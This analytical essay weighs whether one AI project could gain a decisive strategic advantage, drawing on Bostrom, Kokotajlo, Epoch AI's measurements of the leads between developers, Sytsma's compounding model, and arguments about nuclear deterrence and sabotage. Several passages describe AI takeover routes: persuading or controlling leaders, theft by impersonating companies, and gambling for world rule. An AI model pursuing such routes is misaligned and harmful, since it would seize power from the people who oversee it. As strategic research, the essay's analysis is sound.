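Diffusion works against a leader. Rivals can read its publications, take apart its products or hire its staff, and they can avoid its mistakes. Bostrom thought diffusion had become faster over the centuries. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans didn't master porcelain until the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after Chinese potters. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, by the early 1970s. They kept the ideas secret, but academics discovered them independently and announced them in 1976 and 1978.

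Bostrom compared a follower to a racing cyclist, who loses the shelter of the riders ahead by dropping too far back. A project that is slightly behind can understand what the leader is doing and copy it. One that is far behind may lack the knowledge or equipment to use the leader's latest methods. The leader could also sabotage its rivals, and it may get better at keeping secrets, partly because an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

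The comparison is reasonable for imitation but weaker for theft. Bostrom noted elsewhere that an AI might be especially easy to steal, since a thief could carry the software off on a memory device. Someone who steals the finished program doesn't have to understand it. In the comments on Grace's page, Larks asked why a government that had a rival's code could not simply run it. DanielFilan suggested that the government might be slow to realise its own approach was losing, and that the code might be suited to different computers. These are reasons for a delay, though even a few months could matter.

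More recent experience has mostly led people to expect convergence. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay introducing a report on whether an early lead could compound, cites the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when a Chinese laboratory working under American export controls seemed to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The essay notes that equally good models need not bring equal economic results, since one company might turn a similar model into a much larger advantage. DeepSeek's success also doesn't refute the cycling comparison, because DeepSeek was close enough behind to benefit from other people's work, while Bostrom was worried about a follower too far behind to do so.

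### The worked example

Bostrom used a short calculation to show that one project might win even if two were going through takeoff at the same time. He assumed that takeoff lasts twelve months, that crossover comes nine months in, and that the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader then reaches superintelligence at month 12, three months before the rival reaches crossover and begins its fastest growth.

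The general condition follows easily. Let *T* be the length of takeoff, *C* the time from its start to crossover, and *L* the lead. The leader finishes at time *T* and the follower reaches crossover at time *L* + *C*. The leader finishes first if *L* + *C* > *T*, or

*L* > *T* − *C*

The lead must be longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence. In Bostrom's example that time is three months, so the six-month lead is enough.

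| | Leader at crossover | Leader finishes | Follower at crossover | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's example, 6-month lead | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 15 | More than 3 months |
| Same takeoff, 2-month lead | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 11 | More than 3 months |
| Takeoff ten times slower, 6-month lead | Month 90 | Month 120 | Month 96 | More than 30 months |

With a lead of two months, the follower reaches crossover a month before the leader finishes. If the takeoff is ten times slower, the follower reaches crossover two years before. The condition fails in both cases, but a follower one month past crossover might still be hopelessly behind if growth is as steep as in Bostrom's second equation, whereas two years should give it time to develop considerable abilities.

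Five of the six Cold War gaps were longer than three months, and three were longer than thirty. If AI leads were like those, slowing takeoff tenfold would make a single winner less likely without making one very unlikely. The trouble is that the leader would have to preserve a thirty-month lead through seven and a half years of publication, theft and staff changes before it even reached crossover. The calculation leaves all of this out, because it keeps the lead fixed and puts both projects on the same curve. (It also assumes that a finished superintelligence can defeat a project three months short of crossover, which is a question about domination and not about speed.)

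Bostrom illustrated the growing gap with two cyclists climbing a steep hill. When the one in front passes the top and accelerates down the other side, the distance between them increases. But if they ride equally well, the second reaches both the top and the bottom the same number of seconds after the first.

### A thirty per cent chance, and a mistake

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed for the sake of argument that, as Christiano forecast, the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move ten to a hundred times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

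He began with war, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. His evidence was mostly about weapons, such as iron-hulled steamships that could each defeat an entire fleet of older vessels. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. The comparison somewhat overstates the modern army's advantage, because that army would need fuel and spare parts that the older world could not make.

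Kokotajlo explained how a project might get so far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Each project can use everything public as well as its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research would. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also did not think the leader would have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind had gone for years without making a profit.

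In his illustrative scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he said would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. By his own multipliers, it would be like 5 to 50 years, and it would reach the thirty-year mark only if progress were at least sixty times faster than it was then. Some months later, he found a much larger error himself.

Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If one project has 90 more ideas than its rival, and the rival gains 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If general progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 a year and can reach the leader's present position in less than four months. This happens even if none of the leader's secrets leak, because it would now need a lead of 900 ideas to stay three years ahead.

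Whether the leader can collect that many depends on where its progress comes from. If both projects keep everything secret, they are like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. Kokotajlo then supposed that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which makes the lead in time much shorter. He thought keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

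In reply to a commenter, Kokotajlo allowed that the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas after all. The original argument would still fail. If thirty years of progress at the old rate was worth 900 ideas, a leader that is 90 ideas ahead needs a lead ten times as large, and faster progress elsewhere doesn't supply the missing ideas.

Kokotajlo said the correction brought him close to the opposite conclusion, at least to the extent that progress is distributed among many projects, but he did not give a new percentage. He still believed that a shorter lead would be decisive in a faster-moving world, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were reasonably common. He also thought it would probably be enough for a single company to be doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. So the argument holds mainly if progress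 is gradual but concentrated. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he had doubted that a company could.

### Putting a probability on it

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the name "polarity problem" for the question of how likely a single dominant AI is, given that at least one AI seeks power strategically. In their simplest model, the first such AI prepares an attack and the second prepares a defence. Takeoff here means the time an AI needs to become able to act on its own and plan either of these, which may be well before superintelligence. The first AI can attack after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag, plus its own takeoff time, plus its defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so a single AI prevails if

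attack time < lag + defence time

This seems to contradict the worked example, in which a slower takeoff helped the follower. The cancellation depends on the assumption that takeoff takes every AI equally long, so a six-month lag at the start is still six months at the end. Kokotajlo's correction is a reason to doubt that assumption when most progress is public, because a follower that can use the leader's published methods may go through takeoff faster than the leader did.

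Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use sample figures, which they don't offer as forecasts, to show how to obtain a probability from the inequality. For someone confident that the lag will last months while attack and defence take days, the sample figures give at least a 92% chance of a single winner. In another example, the average lag is 15 units of time, attack takes 30 and defence takes 3, and the chance is about 0.3%. Doubling only the average lag, to 30, would raise that chance to about 75%.

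Having more projects should shorten the lag between the leader and its rivals, while unpredictable jumps in capability could lengthen it. More projects also make it harder for the leader to win outright, because it must overcome every rival's defence and divide its resources among the attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself first, because an unseen leader might already be preparing to attack.

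## How large the leads between AI developers have been

These calculations depend heavily on the lag between the leader and its nearest rival. People can already measure this lag, but only for systems well short of takeoff. Most of the useful measurements come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get almost everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Models with results on both an old benchmark and a newer one link the two, which allows a model from 2023 to be compared with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch gave 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet,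 which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

### Who was in front, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4's lead was also large, and in Epoch's data no other company's model came within five points of it during 2023.

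Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports that the lead changed 17 times from then until the summer of 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

Although the median model led for only seven weeks, OpenAI led for most of a 21-month period, and nearly half of the changes were OpenAI replacing its own model. A later list of record-setting models from Epoch AI also has 17 new leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, and in eight of those cases both the old leader and the new one were OpenAI's. From September 2024 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI led for all but 39 days. Google led for 16 of those days in the spring of 2025 and for the other 23 late that year.

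OpenAI's lead was often small. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a model that scored 156.2 and Anthropic released one that scored 155.0. It is unclear whether Anthropic overtook OpenAI in June, because Epoch's later list puts Claude Fable 5 above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, while its earlier table puts it below by 0.3 points.

### From points to weeks

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's estimate is that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate the gap is worth

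2 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.14 years ≈ 52 days

or a little over seven weeks. The uncertainty is larger than the gap. For the top models of that summer, Epoch's 90% intervals extend about three points either way, and three points are worth eleven weeks. It would be reasonable to call the two companies level.

Which model leads also depends on the subject. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Software engineering may be more relevant than mathematics for an AI meant to improve AI. On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two models tied on 9 September, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1.

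All three large American developers released new flagship models in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the 17th. Each of the three came first on some ranking:

- Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis index with 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. But the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that it led only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models were tied at 62.
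- GPT-6.2 Astra came first when Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, compared the new models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity.
- Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena ranking, in which users vote between anonymous answers, in the week that ITHome covered.

The Arena ranking is the least informative here. Its top ten models were within 26 points of one another, and under the usual rating formula a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of votes. Anthropic's February model, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same score as its November model, Fable 5.2, so the ranking can't detect a lead of seven weeks.

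### Why tenure, gap and lag differ

Tenure is the time a model or company spends in first place. The index gap is the difference between two models' index scores on a given day. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level and a follower reaching it. Only the lag corresponds to the "lead" in the condition for a single winner, and the other two can be poor substitutes for it.

A lead estimated from a gap in scores can be much longer than the time rivals take to close most of that gap. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the best model from any other company was 7.5 points behind, which converts to more than six months. Within five weeks DeepSeek had released R1, which was three points behind o1, and within ten weeks Anthropic had a model less than a point behind. The conversion assumes that followers improve at the frontier's average rate. They can improve much faster when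 the leader has shown that a method works, or when they were already about to release something similar.

The gap in scores can also jump while the lag in time stays the same. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151. The best American models had passed that level between October and November 2025, so Kimi was five to six and a half months behind. It trailed the leading model by 7.5 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points, or nine months at the average rate, although Kimi still matched the American models of the previous autumn.

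Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run it. A closed model is available only through its developer or a partner. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress, but the two averages need not match because models arrive unevenly. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, note that the lag is slightly larger than the three months Epoch found in October 2025.

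Open-weight models lag the leading models by roughly four months, which limits how long a leader can keep a given capability to itself. After that, a group that wants the capability can download a comparable model without hiring away staff or stealing anything.

Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, scored 157.3. That falls between the scores of two OpenAI models released in February and March, which puts Kimi K3 about four and a half to five months behind.

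### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

These leads could grow if the leader's AI did more and more of the leader's research. A company can use its best model to build the next one before competitors have access to either. The company gains less from this once the model is on sale, because competitors' engineers can then use that model or one close to it.

AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI finds that the best index score grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. The testing organisation METR tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, and growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with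 more emphasis on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. People introduced both, so the timing isn't evidence that AI had begun to drive its own progress.

A self-sustaining process would probably produce accelerating growth, which Epoch's index hasn't shown so far. Epoch describes the advance since September 2024 as linear. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a gain of just under 15 points a year, which is close to the trend. This evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody knows how much ability a point represents. If each point is harder to gain than the last, the index could rise linearly while research effort grew rapidly, and some of that effort could come from AI.

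Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tested directly whether models can replace researchers, by trying six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two in the title, which topped Epoch's index. Epoch doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from an AI company's, but an AI that can't yet do a research institute's ordinary work to the required standard is unlikely to be ready to run a laboratory alone.

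The most impressive evidence that AI does much of the work of improving itself comes from the companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of an engineer who asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies working nonstop for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. If the account is accurate, one person with a large computing budget did work that would normally take a team. But operating systems are well understood and have many published examples, while improving a frontier model requires discovering things nobody has written down. AI is probably now a substantial help with the engineering, but the public evidence gives little reason to think that it does most of the work of improving itself.

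### What public scores leave out

The index covers models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that partner organisations had been using it to find and fix flaws before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch's list of scored models for April does not include Mythos Preview and shows OpenAI in front. So an unusually capable model was in use for at least a few weeks without affecting the public ranking.

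Developers also withhold some abilities from models they have released. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI keeps the most dangerous capabilities for a small group of vetted users. OpenAI later limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers after it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during tests. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has verified. These restrictions are probably sensible, but they hide leads in one of the areas most relevant to a decisive strategic advantage.

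Some models are never released. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A company might still use such a model internally, or might consider it too unreliable even for that, and outsiders generally can't tell which.

Delays of this kind distort the comparison only if they differ between companies. If two companies are level but one releases its models three months later than the other, then at 14 points a year the slower one will appear to be 3.5 points behind. That is more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1, so the company that appears to be second might actually be first.

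Computing power is the other large unknown. Epoch's estimates, some of them speculative, suggest that OpenAI used about seven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, which reached nearly the same score eight and a half months later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apparently used more than seven times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored three points lower. So the developer that uses more computing power doesn't always rank higher. Computing power may matter more once AI does the research, because a company with ten times the computers could run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Epoch's table has no training estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5, and an index of how good the models are wouldn't show how much computing power each company has.

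### The measured leads against the lead condition

The leading developer can win outright only if its lead is longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence. That time was three months in Bostrom's worked example and thirty months in the slower version.

| Comparison | Approximate lead | More than 3 months? | More than 30 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over other companies' models, 2023–24 | 12 months | Yes | No |
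| The top two companies, September 2026 | 7 weeks | No | No |
| Closed over open-weight models, 2026 | 4 months | Yes | No |
| American over Chinese models, since 2023 | 7 months | Yes | No |

A project has to beat its nearest rival, so the September gap is the most relevant. The open-weight and Chinese lags would matter more if the leading American companies merged, or if a government combined their work. None of the leads is close to thirty months. If takeoff is slow, these leads are fairly strong evidence that several projects would go through it at about the same time, unless the gap widens.

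If the passage from crossover to superintelligence takes three months, the answer is less certain. A lead of seven weeks is too short, but if the leader had kept a model to itself for two months, its lead would grow to about sixteen weeks, which is enough. If the passage takes a few days, a seven-week lead is ample, and even two companies that look level on the index would probably not be close enough.

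The record therefore supports the picture of several close competitors, at least up to the end of 2026. But it covers only companies whose progress still seems to depend mainly on human researchers, published ideas and hardware that others can buy. Followers can catch up most easily under those conditions. The GPT-4 and o1 leads closed under them, but a lead that opened after crossover might not close.

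## Could the leader dominate the world, and would it?

If one project pulled far ahead after crossover, it would still have to turn better AI into more power than anyone else has in order to rule the world. That power would have to be enough to overcome every opponent, including the best armed, and whoever held it would have to choose to use it. People arguing about AI and world domination often treat these steps as one, but a project could stop at any of them. A company might have the best AI but too few computers to do much with it, and a government able to conquer the world might prefer not to.

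### From productivity to power

Christiano's 10,000-fold gain would raise the output of a billion-dollar team to $10 trillion a year. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, puts world output at $100 trillion a year, so the team would produce about a tenth of that. It would need a 100,000-fold gain to match world output.

AI budgets have grown far faster than the world economy since Christiano made his estimate in 2014. Sytsma puts worldwide cloud infrastructure spending at $102.6 billion for the third quarter of 2025, or about $410 billion a year. That is more than any one AI company spends, so it can serve as an upper limit. A smaller figure can be based on the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The same share of today's GDP, roughly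 $30 trillion, is $120 billion.

| Yearly budget | Gain needed for a tenth of world output | Gain needed to match world output |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's team) | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| $120 billion (the Manhattan Project's share of American GDP) | about 83-fold | about 830-fold |
| $410 billion (all cloud infrastructure) | about 24-fold | about 240-fold |

The calculation's assumptions favour the project. The project spends much of its budget on chips and electricity, and a cleverer AI can't get more electricity out of the same power station. If the project does a hundred times as much research or office work, its income will grow less than a hundredfold, because the price of such work will fall.

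Christiano also doubted that a rich project would be a powerful one. In Grace's reading group, he said that AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting, because wars take large investments in personnel and equipment. This was partly why he thought confiscation was the more likely outcome. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, which was completely unprepared, but he expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Preparation has improved to some extent. For example, Anthropic's partners had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. But a project planning to take over the world would presumably keep such a model to itself.

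The commenter diegocaleiro suggested that a project need only surpass the world's armed forces, and this looks stronger with the newer budgets. Armed forces cost about 2.5% of world output, or $2.5 trillion a year, and a $120 billion project could match that with a 21-fold gain. Conquest would take more than this, because the armies also have the ships, missiles and trained soldiers that earlier budgets paid for.

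He also suggested theft, since a project that stole faster than the world economy grew would eventually own most of it without producing anything. At 3% growth the economy adds about $3 trillion a year, so the thefts would have to be enormous. Christiano replied that the plan works only if the AI is better at theft than the rest of the world. diegocaleiro thought the AI might steal a good deal by impersonating companies wherever they exist as names, signatures and bank accounts. It might also imitate the Italian mafia, which ran legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and disrupted cooperation among the rest.

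Persuasion is a simpler way around the shortage of equipment. An AI that advises one side in a war, as Kokotajlo imagined, can use that side's army. Another commenter, TRIZ-Ingenieur, thought that influencing people takes too long to learn, and found that 155 heads of government in five countries had first taken office at an average age of 54. The comparison with politicians is weak because an AI that talks to millions of people a day could get a lifetime of practice very quickly.

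Christiano thought the most realistic route to dominance was a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity went from a small part of the economy to nearly all that counted, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. The change would have to take people by surprise, because otherwise investors and governments would buy up the resource first. Hendrycks and colleagues already describe AI chips as the currency of economic power, so at least some people see that change coming.

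### How a lead might compound

A leader might not need a sudden change. Sytsma uses *decisive economic advantage* for a situation in which an early lead keeps widening through its own effects until the follower can no longer restore the balance. He models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and writes the gap between their incomes per person as

Δ*y* = *α*Δ*κ* + (1 − *α*)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*)

Here Δ*x* is the gap in the quality of technology, Δ*z* is the gap in effective labour per person (which grows as AI does more of the work), and Δ*κ* is the gap in capital per person, all in logarithms. Capital's share of income, *α*, is 0.3. If the leader has technology twice as good as the follower's and twice as much effective labour per person, but no more capital per person, its income is 2.6 times the follower's. Once its capital has grown in proportion to its income, its income is four times the follower's.

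The gap can then widen in several ways. Better AI may help build better AI. Wide use may also produce experience that improves the AI, and the improved AI will have more uses. The leader may also spend its extra income on chips and data centres, which allow wider use even if everyone knows the underlying methods.

Imitation works against all of this. While chips are not the bottleneck, the loop between use and quality makes the lead grow if

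*βρ* > *λ*ₓ*λ*_z

where *β* is how much use improves quality and *ρ* is how much quality increases use. The two *λ*s are negative and give the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close if nothing reinforced them. In one of Sytsma's illustrations both *λ*s are −0.2, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, so 0.81 easily exceeds 0.04 and the lead grows. In another, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and both *λ*s are −0.25. The product 0.005 is then less than 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

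Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three months to two years. Between 39% and 62% of them produced a hundredfold income gap within twenty years, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded. The range of assumptions he chose strongly affects these shares. He drew *λ*ₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and a positive value means that a gap in technology widens on its own, as in an intelligence explosion. About five in eight runs therefore had a positive value, and these account for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about 5%, reached one. In this model, a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion, but it rarely becomes extreme.

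According to Sytsma's essay on the report, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years even with an explosion, which gives rivals time to react. He tested a strong effort to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, beginning once the leader was five times richer. It prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Sytsma adds that such an advantage does not imply that the leader could compel anyone by force.

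### Opponents with nuclear weapons

North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count for most. He argues that a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war and a weaker side that cares more about the outcome may win.

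To avoid nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make that possible by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by greatly improving missile defence. They call the resulting position a "strategic monopoly", which is close to a decisive strategic advantage. They also describe a lesser position, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries in other ways but not cancel their nuclear deterrent.

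Fearon replies that the opponent would have many countermeasures, such as using decoys or keeping submarines in large lakes. It could also hide small bombs in the leader's cities in advance, since smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs across borders. A disarming strike would also involve thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole plan works 37% of the time. Real plans have some redundancy, but it is hard to see how even a very intelligent planner could be confident of success.

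This is a strong argument about states, provided the opponent has time to adapt, but it is less reassuring about an AI acting for itself. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening an attacker's cities, and an AI that nobody controls might not care what happens to them. Fearon says he has no considered view on the threat from such systems. He also concedes that his defences would fail against an AI able to control the minds of generals and leaders, so his argument depends a good deal on how persuasive an AI could become. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a leader deterred by those states could perhaps still dominate all the others.

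### The American atomic monopoly

From July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Joshua Fox argued in the reading group that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Lumifer answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe.

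The size of the arsenal supports Lumifer's view. The United States had about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later, and propeller-driven aircraft would have had to carry them past Soviet air defences. The United States could certainly have killed a great many people, but it probably could not have occupied the Soviet Union. Another commenter thought keeping control of the world would have been very hard even after a victory.

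Some people did want to use the monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Scholars disagree about whether he wanted a war or only wanted to threaten one so that the Soviet Union would accept international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured striking first.

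The American government instead offered a plan for international control, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have run or supervised all dangerous nuclear activity, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The plan would have put one agency in charge of the most powerful weapons, though this would have been well short of a singleton. The Soviet Union refused. The commenter SteveG attributed the refusal to the communist states' minority of votes at the UN. Another difficulty was that the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs.

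*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), argues that no singleton followed because the gap between the two countries was too small for American dominance. If Wu is right, the case is only weak evidence that leaders hold back, because the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage to use. It does show that a government may let a temporary lead run out when the alternative is a very large war with an uncertain result. Grace added that any small group within the project would have found it hard to dominate the world, even if the United States as a whole had managed it.

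### Why a leader might hold back

Bostrom argued that human organisations have reasons for restraint that might not apply to an AI. The first reason in the list Wu quotes is a bounded utility function, meaning that beyond some point further gains hardly matter. In the reading group, Larks considered a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed. A government with a prosperous country to lose would probably refuse, but an AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would accept if it had less than half of what it could win.

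People also follow rules, such as not starting wars, without recalculating the benefits each time. They are often confused or uncertain about their own strength. Conquest also requires many people to cooperate, and some may refuse to fight or worry about what the victor will do to them afterwards. An AI made up of obedient copies could avoid this last problem. If people still controlled the AI, their scruples would still matter, but they might no longer need an army of people who shared their plans.

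Bostrom's contrast may be too sharp. Developers can train an AI to follow rules, or give it goals it can satisfy with modest resources, though they may fail. Wu accepts the contrast and goes further, claiming that the parts of an AI system would never betray the whole because their interests are identical. That seems too confident, since copies of the same AI with different instructions may well work against one another.

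Wu objects instead that an AI with several objectives would not necessarily want power over the world. This is true, but having several objectives is not much of a safeguard. Sebastian_Hagen, another member of the reading group, pointed out that an AI could form a singleton without being selfish. An AI that wanted only to prevent murder and torture, and otherwise to leave everyone alone, could still do this more easily if nobody could overrule it. Additional objectives may give it further reasons to want that power.

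Wu has a better argument about the rivals. They only need to resist the leader, which usually takes less time than becoming able to dominate it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this corresponds to a short defence time, which makes a single winner much less likely. Wu adds that the leader may not know about every competitor, and it can't disable one it hasn't found. These arguments are about whether the leader could succeed, though, and a leader that might fail could still try.

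### Rivals who act first

The leader's intentions may not matter if its rivals act before learning what they are. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to a strategic monopoly. Rivals have a reason to stop such a project because it could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate them. A state that expects sabotage should therefore not attempt a monopoly. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

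The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt its training data, or quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, a state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and later with missiles. At the most extreme, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

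Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default, because large data centres are hard to hide or defend. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. Satellites would be able to see a desert compound for a national superintelligence project. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance, placing data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, to keep the threat from turning into general war. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear attack.

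In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi objected that all this requires common knowledge. Each government would have to take superintelligence seriously, know that at least one rival did too, and believe that the rival would attack and either succeed or start a total war. Governments might not notice the threat, or might notice and decide not to risk a war over it. North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it building a bomb, and a bomb is much easier to recognise than the approach of superintelligence. thezvi also expected sabotage to become harder as AI systems did more of the work and checked it for errors, and doubted that a few months' delay would achieve much.

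The small leads between companies make the last problem worse. Delaying the leading American company by three months would put another American company in front, since the top two were only about seven weeks apart in September 2026. Based on the average lag since 2023, a Chinese saboteur would have to halt progress at several American companies at once for about seven months just to draw level, which would be hard to do secretly.

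If Fearon is right that reaching superintelligence first doesn't let a state disarm its nuclear rivals, those rivals also have much less reason to risk a war by attacking its data centres. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike is technically impossible.

Mueller's methods for averting such attacks are hard to combine with the sabotage proposal. One is to harden and conceal AI facilities so that attacks look unlikely to succeed, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to do this. Another is to threaten retaliation, but a government can't easily retaliate if it doesn't know who attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that some cyberattacks would look like ordinary training failures. This resemblance may prevent a quarrel over a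 particular attack, but it could also lead a government to blame a rival for an accident.

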